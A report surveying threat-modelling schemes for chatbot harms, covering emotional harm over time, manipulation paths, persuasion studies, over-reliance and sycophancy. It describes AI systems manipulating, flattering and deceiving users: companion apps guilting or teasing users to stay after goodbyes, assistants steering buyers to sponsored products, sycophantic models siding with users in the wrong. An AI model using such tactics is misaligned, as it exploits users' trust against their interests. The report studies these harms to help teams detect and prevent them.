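A reviewer who reads only one conversation may miss a harm that emerges over a year. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts emotional harms by how long they take to develop. A single-turn harm comes from one reply, such as one that encourages a person in crisis to hurt themselves. A multi-turn harm builds up through replies that may each look acceptable. A long-term harm changes what people feel, want and expect from others.

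They argue that these harms differ in kind as well as in length, because time affects whether the person can notice the harm. Someone who has gradually stopped caring about old friends may not feel that anything is missing. Each kind of harm also needs different evidence. A reviewer can catch a single-turn harm by checking a reply and a multi-turn harm by reading the whole exchange. For long-term harm, asking users how they feel at the time is not enough, since they may sincerely say that all is well.

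Training has the same blind spot. The people who rate a model's replies judge them one at a time, so their ratings don't measure how a thousand warm, agreeable replies affect someone. Better raters would not solve the problem unless they also saw longer histories.

Ifländer and colleagues consider both time and whether the harm falls on an individual, a group, a third party or society. They cite research in which people who used sycophantic systems became surer that they were right and less willing to settle conflicts. Third parties are easy to overlook, but if a man asks a flattering chatbot about a quarrel with his wife, she may be harmed without ever having used it. Ifländer and colleagues therefore treat sycophancy as a route to harm and not as a harm in itself, so a threat model that follows them has to record the harms it leads to.

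The boundary between multi-turn and long-term harm is unclear. Both build up gradually, and the summary table puts them in a single column. A more practical distinction could be to call a harm multi-turn if one conversation is enough to reveal it, and long-term if it appears only across conversations or in the user's life outside them.

The scheme also covers only harm that works through emotion. It would not cover the man who lost money on his pension if he simply believed a calm, wrong answer.

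### From feature to harm

Time says when a harm appears but not what produced it. El-Sayed and colleagues trace a chain from a feature of the model, through a psychological mechanism, to a harm. Their six mechanisms are:

- trust and rapport;
- anthropomorphism, which means seeing human qualities in something that is not human;
- personalisation;
- deception and lack of transparency;
- manipulative strategies, such as threats and scaremongering;
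- changes to the way the chatbot presents a choice.

Suppose a chatbot has a memory feature that stores a user's worry about money. The chatbot writes a message aimed at that worry, which is personalisation, and exaggerates the danger of going without insurance, which is a manipulative strategy. The user buys a policy he doesn't need. The company could break this chain by limiting what the chatbot remembers, training a filter to catch exaggerated dangers, or keeping personal worries out of sales conversations.

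El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms by their risk of process harm, the wrong in the manipulative attempt itself. Deception and manipulative strategies rank highest and personalisation lowest. For example, telling a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car personalises the advice without undermining the traveller's reasoning. They chose process harm partly because a developer can judge it without knowing who the user is.

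That makes the ranking practical for a developer but is also its main weakness. In the insurance example, the lowest-ranked mechanism makes the scaremongering effective. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can make manipulation more effective and that the level of risk probably depends on the combination of features. They describe the ranking as a way to decide what to work on first.

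Their paper covers the user's circumstances, including age, mental health and the setting, mainly in an appendix. The chain describes persuasion, so it also barely covers someone who copies a chatbot's unintentional error because checking is tedious.

### Extending a privacy method

A team may not want a new method at all if it already has one that its engineers know. LINDDUN, an established method, does for privacy what STRIDE does for security. The team checks a data flow diagram for seven types of threat, whose initials form the name:

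- linking pieces of data about a person;
- identifying the person;
- non-repudiation, which leaves someone unable to deny what they said or did;
- detecting that someone is involved in something;
- data disclosure, meaning that a system collects or shares too much;
- unawareness and unintervenability, where people don't know what happens to their data or cannot control it;
- non-compliance with laws and standards.

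Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026), in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, extended this list to generative AI. They reviewed the research on privacy attacks, then examined a chatbot that answers employees' questions about topics such as holiday allowance, and found 127 threats in it. Some of what they found did not fit LINDDUN, so they added new entries, including "interference with personal decision making" in the unawareness and unintervenability category.

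Their example is a chatbot that tells an employee her holiday is approved and later denies having said so, which makes her doubt her memory. They attribute this kind of threat to a combination of factors: the chatbot talks like a person, users often don't understand how it works, it can infer a lot about them, and it tends not to disagree.

They then tried the extended method on an assistant that can book travel, order food and write messages. Only nine of the 98 threats they found depended on the new entries. The old categories covered the rest, which supports extending a known method. An organisation that already reviews its products for privacy can add a check for manipulation with little extra work, using a diagram drawn before anything is built. The diagram also shows what information a chatbot has about its users, which matters because personal information makes manipulation easier.

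However, a diagram cannot show how the employee interprets the message. The one new entry on decision-making has to cover everything from a false denial about a holiday to encouragement of self-harm. A person who relies on a companion app for comfort, but has made no bad decision because of it, does not fit well anywhere in the list.

### One conversation, five readings

The exchange about the client's father is short enough to analyse under every scheme. The table shows what a reviewer using each scheme might flag and do next.

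| Scheme | What the reviewer would flag | Evidence to collect next | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model | A reply that endorses a harmful belief, with an unknown effect on real clients | The rate of such replies in many tests, then a clinically supervised study with people | Train the model to explore such beliefs |
| Fit between user and system | Cognitive overreach, too much warmth and an unclear role | Expert reading of more transcripts | Have the chatbot ask what else could explain the father's behaviour |
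| Time | Little in the reply alone, but a risk of build-up and of damage to the relationship with the father | Full histories and later interviews | Change course after repeated validation |
| Feature to harm | Agreeableness and simulated empathy, which build trust and make the chatbot seem human | A comparison of versions with and without these features | Remove phrases that imply human feeling |
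| Privacy method | Private details about two people in the company's records, and a reply that echoes a belief back to the client | A data flow diagram and the rules for deleting records | Store less, and add a check for replies that distort decisions |

The father has no part in the conversation, and only two of the schemes lead a reviewer directly to him. A reviewer using the time scheme would see that his relationship with his daughter may suffer, and one using the privacy method would see that a company now has his behaviour on file without his knowledge.

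LCAM gives the fullest account of the reply itself, but Reani and Tian chose the exchange to demonstrate LCAM, so the comparison favours it. The scheme of Weidinger and colleagues adds less detail but makes it obvious that nobody has tested how such a reply affects a real client, which is a serious gap. The other readings describe plausible harms so specifically that a team could forget nobody has observed them.

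None of the five has a layer for how the company makes money from the conversation. A reviewer has to take that from the scope statement, which lists who might be influencing the user and why.

### When layers overlap

A sceptic might say the counselling example proves the layers don't work, because Reani and Tian put a single reply in four of their five layers. If reviewers cannot keep the layers separate, dividing up the problem may only add paperwork.

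Reani and Tian expect their layers to overlap, because the layers are a vocabulary for analysis and not separate parts of the mind. A reviewer should look for the main kind of failure and ask the question that goes with it. They give tests for close cases. A warning in small print at the end of a long answer is mainly a perceptual problem, while a prominent warning too vague to act on is a cognitive one. If an investor asks about "risk", meaning the chance of long-term losses, and the chatbot talks about short-term price swings, the problem is semantic. If the chatbot interprets the question correctly but explains the trade-offs in a way the investor cannot weigh up, the problem is cognitive. "I understand exactly how you feel" is an affective failure, and also an ethical one if it makes the user think the chatbot is qualified to give therapy.

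Weidinger and colleagues likewise describe the boundaries between their layers as gradual, and say that one method can serve two of them. When a tester tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model, the result is evidence about the model's capability. The effort required is evidence about human interaction, because it suggests how easily a malicious user could do the same.

These replies are convincing when a team uses layers to find problems, as GDS recommends for STRIDE, but less so when it counts them. If the team records one bad chatbot response as an affective, a cognitive and an ethical failure, its report will show three problems instead of one, and a product with more thorough reviewers will look worse than its rivals. The team can avoid this by giving each incident one record and one main layer, and noting the other layers beside it. Choosing the main layer still takes judgement.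 Reani and Tian assign some features of the counselling dialogue to two layers, and a team has to check whether independent reviewers would agree before it relies on the counts.

A team should merge two layers if they would always lead it to the same evidence and the same fix, which is the best test of a boundary. The small-print warning and the vague warning belong in different layers because one needs moving and the other needs rewriting. Layers can also interact, which is different from overlapping: a failure in one makes a failure in another more harmful. A team that merges layers too readily won't be able to see these interactions.

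### Matching the layers to the decision

A team should choose the scheme whose layers match the evidence it can get and the changes it can still make.

A design review has a diagram and a list of planned features to work from, but no conversations. The extended LINDDUN and the chain from feature to harm suit this stage, when a feature is still easy to leave out. LCAM is a better choice for auditing a running product, which has real conversations to read. The time scheme helps auditors decide how much of each user's history to read. For a release decision, distance from the model is the most useful, because it shows whether the evidence comes from tests of the model alone or also from people. A manager who sees only capability results then knows that the effect on users is still a guess. Systemic effects mostly appear after release, so the manager has to rely on forecasts and small pilots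 to judge them beforehand.

One main scheme out of the five is usually enough, with a second if it could change the decision. Each extra scheme takes reviewers' time and produces more findings to sort, many of them the same problem under another name.

For example, when the Compass team plans the memory feature, its data flow diagram might show that users' remarks about debt would reach the part of the system that recommends loans. The chain from feature to harm shows how Compass could use those remarks to push a loan that pays it commission, so the team blocks that flow before writing any code. After launch, auditors read conversations with users who have lost their jobs and find that Compass tends to mention the cheapest loan in the last line of a long answer. LCAM calls this perceptual underfit, and the team moves the cheapest loan to the top.

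Tests before the next release show that the model now puts the cheapest loan first every time. But in a trial with 200 people, most still choose the more expensive loan because Compass describes it more warmly. With only the capability results, the team would have released the new version, but after the trial it holds the version back and rewrites the descriptions.

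## Tracing the paths by which a chatbot manipulates

The Compass team rewrote its loan descriptions because the warmer wording was selling the more expensive loan. It still needs to know what led the model to write that way, which users are most open to it and what their choice costs them. A manipulation path sets this out in six steps:

1. the goal, meaning what somebody gains by influencing the user;
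2. the opening, the moment or circumstance that gives the influence a chance;
3. the technique, which is what the chatbot does;
4. the effect on the user's reasoning;
5. the belief or action that changes;
6. the loss, and who bears it.

In the loan case, Compass earns commission from one lender. When a user who has just lost his job asks about borrowing, the chatbot describes that lender's loan more warmly. The user judges the loans by how they sound instead of what they cost, so he takes the more expensive one and pays an extra £30 a month.

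El-Sayed and colleagues trace the chain from feature to harm, which is the middle of the path. The path also includes the goal and the opening, which gives the team a place to record the company's income.

Every step is a claim that could be wrong. If the user compares the interest rates anyway, the path fails at the fourth step, and the attempt is a process harm in which nobody loses money. Each step is also a place to intervene. The company could stop taking commission on loans, keep recommendations out of conversations about job loss, or show the total cost of each loan side by side. Sometimes nobody intended the influence, and the goal is left blank.

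### A companion app that profits from longer chats

1. Goal: the company earns money from subscriptions, adverts and purchases in the app, so it gains when people stay.
2. Opening: late one evening, a user types that she is going to bed.
3. Technique: the chatbot replies that there is one more thing it wanted to tell her.
4. Effect on reasoning: she is curious, and leaving now feels rude.
5. Changed action: she asks what it is, and the chat carries on.
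6. Loss: she sleeps less, and if this happens most nights she has less energy for work and friends.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tests most of these steps. It first checks that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of past conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest.

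They then held 200 short chats on each of six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the user's side, although their abstract calls the farewells real. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

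Flourish shows that a company can avoid these replies, but the study doesn't establish that the other five companies chose to use them. All five make money from engagement, yet their rates of such replies differ more than fourfold, so income can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 US adults talk to a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

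| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | n/a | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretend physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
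| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most common tactic was among the weakest, so how often a tactic was used was again a poor guide to how well it worked, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. The hint worked best and didn't make people want to quit. A company that watched only complaints and cancellations would see no reason to remove it.

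Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some offered to come back later even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

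The evidence is weakest on the loss to the user. The hint kept people in the conversation about 80 seconds longer, which harms nobody by itself. Serious loss of sleep would take many such nights, and the experiments don't show whether the hint keeps working when it is repeated night after night.

### An assistant paid to steer purchases

1. Goal: a manufacturer pays the company behind a shopping assistant for every dishwasher it sells.
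2. Opening: a user with £400 to spend asks which dishwasher to buy, because he has no time to compare thirty of them.
3. Technique: the assistant praises the sponsor's £480 model at length and gives a suitable £400 model one flat sentence.
4. Effect on reasoning: he takes this for neutral advice and doesn't ask what it left out.
5. Changed action: he buys the £480 model.
6. Loss: he has spent £80 more than he needed to.

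The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues help show which of these steps most influences what people choose. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, not significantly more than with ordinary search. The share rose to 61.2% only when the researchers told the model to persuade. An auditor who checks the order of the results but not the wording would miss most of the effect.

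The fourth step also has good support. Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. Those who did could usually name the promoted book, so the hard part was suspecting bias in the first place. But when the model concealed its intent, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, which is still almost double the rate for search.

As with the companion app, the loss is the least certain part. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar for their book, and people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were probably no worse than the others. A real sponsor may pay because its product is more expensive or harder to sell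 on its merits.

### Why manipulation passes for help

A team filling in the technique step can start from an existing catalogue. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, reviewed research on dark patterns, which are design choices that deceive or manipulate users against their interests. Their report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five groups:

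- exploiting data and memory, for instance with false assurances of privacy;
- misleading people, as when a chatbot claims to be a therapist;
- prolonging use beyond what the user intended;
- creating a false emotional connection, for example through pretended vulnerability;
- pressing people to spend money.

The catalogue lists possible patterns but doesn't measure how often they occur. The measures it recommends also need testing. One of them, clearly labelling sponsored recommendations, had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' experiments.

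A dark pattern on a website is often a visible feature, such as a pale grey cancel button, but in a chat it may be a friendly sentence that would be helpful in another conversation. Joshi and colleagues argue that people can know they are talking to a machine and still respond to its rapport, because the patterns draw on ordinary habits such as returning a favour. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise doubt that knowing this is enough to stop people from treating a fluent chatbot as if it had a mind.

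Tests such as DarkBench use a language model to judge whether replies are manipulative. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, instead asked 34 people about eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply. Participants readily objected to false authority, sexualised role-play, prying questions and signs of a commercial motive. They often accepted politeness, flattery and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement.

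Some participants recognised a pattern and liked it anyway, because it was comforting, convenient or fun. This complicates the fourth step, since someone who recognises a compliment as flattery and enjoys it may still be reasoning well. A team therefore needs evidence about the person before it calls the reply manipulation. The study was small, and people comparing two replies side by side are probably more alert than they would be at home. If so, ordinary users miss even more, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a product does not manipulate them.

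### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best evidence on technique comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The experiments compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

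Providing facts persuaded people more than using psychological techniques did. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the user's moral values, and providing plenty of evidence. Models told to provide evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to moral values were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

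Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers estimated that ten times the computing power would add 1.6. They also trained a model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies. Using it to choose replies raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A fraudster or propagandist therefore doesn't need a leading company's model, and can avoid that company's safeguards by using a different one.

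Personalisation had little effect. Giving the model facts about the user, or training it on such facts, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. El-Sayed and colleagues also ranked personalisation last among their mechanisms, though for a different reason. However, the models given personal information in these experiments had only some demographic details and the person's opinion on one issue. A companion app may have a year of private conversations with a user, and its purpose may have nothing to do with politics.

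The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent facts made more false claims and was no more convincing.

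The advantage of supplying evidence also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction in the first of two experiments and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the instruction cut the share of people the model won over from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A team should therefore test the model it uses.

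This complicates the word "manipulation", since giving people facts is usually considered honest persuasion. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people across four experiments talked by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the best human group. Whether participants thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

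The researchers cannot tell why making more claims persuades people more. If people are just impressed by the number of claims, the technique bypasses their reasoning and counts as manipulation. If a longer list makes people more likely to find an argument that convinces them, it may not be manipulation. A persuasion score alone doesn't show that a chatbot manipulates, so a team has to look at how the chatbot changed people's minds.

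### How strong AI persuasion is

Sceptics doubt that hyper-persuasion, the power to talk almost anyone into almost anything, is a serious threat at present. They argue that psychologists' best-known influence techniques have small and often short-lived effects, and that chatbots mostly use the same techniques. On this view, a criminal or a misaligned model could not count on a single conversation to make an official break the rules, and the gradual development of dependence on companion apps deserves more of researchers' attention.

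The follow-up to the 2026 experiments gives them some support. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The setting also makes the chatbot look more influential than it would be in ordinary use, because participants were in a paid study and few other people may choose to argue about policy with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour. Voters' feelings about candidates may be harder to shift than their views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a *Nature* study in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

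But the effects look less modest when compared with human persuasion. The AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Of participants who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human persuaders. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video, though the video lasted a minute at most and the chatbots had far longer to make their case.

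Others reply that strength per conversation is the wrong thing to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, across digital media, messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A weak influence on everyone can outweigh a strong one on a few, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. This argument about reach is good, but the related argument about long exposure has less support, because the same researchers say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or increase an effect. People may instead get used to a chatbot's arguments and discount them.

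Fading opinions also limit harm only if the harm depends on a lasting belief. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. Some months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation, but participants had already given the first one. That donation was tiny and went to a good cause, but a scam victim's money would also be gone by the time the persuasion wore off.

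A chatbot can do widespread damage while falling well short of hyper-persuasion. The sceptics are right that none of this reaches that level, since even the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions in the 2025 experiments moved people about 16 points on average.

### Ranking the paths

The risk from a path depends on how often a chatbot can use it as well as how strongly it persuades. Political argument would rank near the top on persuasive strength and delaying a user's goodbye near the bottom, but counting opportunities changes the ranking. If a companion app handles a million conversations a day, 11.5% of them include a goodbye (the lowest rate that De Freitas and colleagues found), and 37.4% of the chatbot's replies to those goodbyes are manipulative, the app makes about 43,000 attempts a day. Each attempt has only a small effect, but unlike political argument,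 it doesn't require the user to agree to a debate first.

Persuasive strength should therefore be one consideration among several. A path deserves a higher place if its opening arises often, if users are unlikely to notice the technique, or if the loss remains after the influence has worn off. The team should also record which steps have evidence behind them. A gap doesn't make a path unlikely, but it does tell the team what to test next. Compass might rank three of its paths like this:

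| Path | How often the opening arises | Whether the loss lasts | Evidence | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wording steers users to loans that pay commission | Often, since many users ask about money | Yes, for as long as the loan runs | Good for cheap purchases, but not for loans | 1 |
| Replies delay users who say goodbye | Every day | Only if the delays add up | Good that people stay, none on lasting harm | 2 |
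| A flood of facts changes a user's view of a tax policy | Seldom | Mostly not, because the effect fades within months | Good in paid studies | 3 |

The team may still start with how the model responds to goodbyes, because it can train the model within weeks to accept them. To end the commission on loans, the team would have to persuade the managers who set the company's sales targets.

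## Tracing the paths to over-reliance and emotional dependence

The warm loan description and the delayed goodbye both earn somebody money, but people also come to harm from using chatbots when nobody profits. A man asks Compass how much of his redundancy pay is taxable, gets a wrong figure and spends money he owes in tax. A woman starts talking to Compass every night after her divorce, gets sensible answers, and a year later cannot get through a bad day without it.

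A threat model needs separate paths for these two cases, rather than one labelled over-reliance, because they need different remedies. A more accurate AI model would have saved the man but done nothing for the woman. Freire and colleagues make the same distinction in their list of the dangers of treating AI as human-like, where they separate epistemic risks, which concern what people know and believe, from affective risks, which concern feelings and attachments.

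| Step | Following wrong advice | Coming to need the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The user cannot easily judge the answer | The user is lonely or upset, and the chatbot is available |
| What the chatbot does | Gives a fluent wrong answer | Offers comfort |
| What the user does | Accepts it without checking | Feels better and comes back |
| Habit | Checks less the next time | Turns to the chatbot before turning to people |
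| Loss | Money, health or a bad decision | Friendships, sleep or the ability to cope alone |

A user can over-rely on a conversational AI within a minute by accepting one wrong answer. Emotional dependence usually takes weeks or months to develop, and every step before the last may benefit the user.

### Measuring reliance on advice

Two rates describe how well a person uses advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice the person follows, and under-reliance is the share of right advice the person rejects. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions and it gets 20 of them wrong. He follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones:

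- over-reliance = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- under-reliance = 16 ÷ 80 = 20%

He made 28 mistakes, 12 by following the chatbot's wrong answers and 16 by rejecting its right ones. Over-reliance therefore caused fewer of his mistakes, even though it looks like the bigger problem. He would have made only 20 mistakes if he had followed every answer.

Now suppose the company adds a warning that the chatbot can be wrong. The user still can't tell which answers are wrong, so he becomes warier of all of them. He follows only 6 of the wrong answers, which halves his over-reliance to 30%, but he rejects 32 of the right ones, which doubles his under-reliance to 40%. He now makes 38 mistakes. The warning prevents 6 mistakes from over-reliance but causes 16 from under-reliance, so it is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. That may well be true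 for medicine doses, but it probably isn't for film recommendations.

Both rates will fall only if the user gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A link to the tax office's own page would help by letting him check the figure. Many of the usual remedies are less reliable. Liu and colleagues point out that explanations can backfire, and that a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. Measures that force people to think before they accept an answer take effort and can lead to under-reliance.

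The rates also become harder to interpret as models improve. If only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, someone who follows all of them has an over-reliance rate of 100% but makes only two mistakes. A user with the original rates of 60% and 20% would make about 21. A team should therefore report the number and severity of mistakes alongside the rates. Even two mistakes can be disastrous, and a person who has seen 98 good answers in a row is unlikely to be looking for errors.

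### What over-reliance looks like on screen

In ordinary use, a company rarely knows which answers are wrong, so Liu and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They recruited 77 people at two universities, with an average age of 22, and gave them a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each task:

- **Ranking 15 items** by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong order and invented reasons for it. Participants also did a ranking without the chatbot, for comparison.
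- **Summarising a 700-word science article.** The chatbot altered eleven facts. It wrote, for instance, that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particles.
- **Planning a trip to Copenhagen.** The chatbot supplied 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, it depended on how much worse participants did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and a program grouped similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers then looked for groups with unusually high or low over-reliance and found five signs:

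- **Pasting.** People who over-relied pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. Those with low over-reliance pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.
- **Reading first.** Some people with low over-reliance read the task closely before they used the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.
- **Going back for every step.** In the ranking task, people who over-relied returned to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.
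- **Rough editing.** People who over-relied scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and moved a large block of text. Others changed particular words.
- **Doubting, then giving in.** Some people who over-relied paused, questioned the chatbot about an answer and then accepted it.

The last sign is the most worrying because these people had noticed that something might be wrong. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". They checked the answer with the same chatbot that had made the error. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its mistakes, and an ordinary model might have backed down. But some models also abandon correct answers when a user objects, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor test of whether an answer is right. A threat model should require that answers be checked outside the conversation.

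The signs are only correlations, and some came from groups of seven or nine people. Participants were short of time and had instructions to use the chatbot, so some may have pasted quickly just to finish. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. They also didn't measure how much correct advice the careful participants rejected, so a product that interrupted everyone who pasted quickly might raise under-reliance without anyone noticing.

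### Four weeks with a chatbot

The second path is harder to study because researchers can't make people lonely the way they can plant errors in a summary, but they can vary the chatbot and how people use it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which includes compulsive use.

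No condition had a significant effect on these outcomes. Participants were not detectably lonelier or more dependent after using an engaging voice rather than text, or after having personal conversations rather than other kinds. The trial could have missed small effects because each text or voice group had only about 330 participants. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

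Participants who used the chatbot most tended to have worse outcomes. But they chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to the trial, linked voice to better well-being after adjusting for how long people talked. This adjustment weakens the evidence because the voice may itself have influenced how long people talked, so people who talked to different versions for the same length of time may have differed to begin with.

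The main part of the paper covers ordinary use of ChatGPT. The researchers, from OpenAI and MIT, used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, or dependence on the chatbot for validation, in more than 3 million conversations, so that nobody had to read them. They compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

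The signs were generally more common in power users' conversations. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users can therefore obscure a serious problem among a few. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a problem affecting one in a thousand would have reached at least 400,000 people.

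Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Power users were slightly more likely than others to see ChatGPT as a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users, because it relied on volunteers and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

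### Which came first

Heavy use and dependence could go together for several reasons. The chatbot may make people dependent, or people who are already struggling may use it more. Something else may also cause both, as when someone loses a job and has empty days and nobody to talk to. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) add in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an assistant can contribute to isolation and be a response to it at the same time.

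The correlation between heavy use and loneliness can be misleading. Suppose 200 of an app's 1,000 users were lonely before they installed it, and the app has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 800. The app then has 180 heavy users, of whom 100 (56%) are lonely, and 820 light users, of whom 100 (12%) are lonely. Heavy users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, but only because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users.

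Measuring people before and after they use the app shows who was lonely at the start, but losing a job between the two measurements could still explain a change. The best evidence would come from randomly varying how much people use the app, for example by paying half of the volunteers to stop for a month. If the friendships or sleep of those who stopped improved more than everyone else's, the app was probably doing harm. If they became lonelier, it was probably helping.

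### How sycophancy feeds both paths

Researchers can easily make a chatbot more or less agreeable, so the evidence on sycophancy includes several randomised experiments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often eleven models approved of what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current rates may differ.

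In the team's most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot approved of what they had done and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply, and the effects were about one and a half to three times as large. When participants in these two experiments wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

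Sycophancy contributes to the first path because users are least likely to check a wrong answer when it is the one they hoped for. Participants also rated the approving replies as better and trusted the chatbot more, and some praised it as "objective" or "fair". The effect on their judgement was larger when they saw the adviser as objective.

People trusted the same reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much, so the disclosure didn't protect them. As Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance suggests, being more sceptical doesn't necessarily make users safer.

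Sycophancy may contribute to emotional dependence by giving people a reason to return. Participants rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher after the approving chat than after the disapproving one. These ratings measure intention after one conversation, which is far from dependence.

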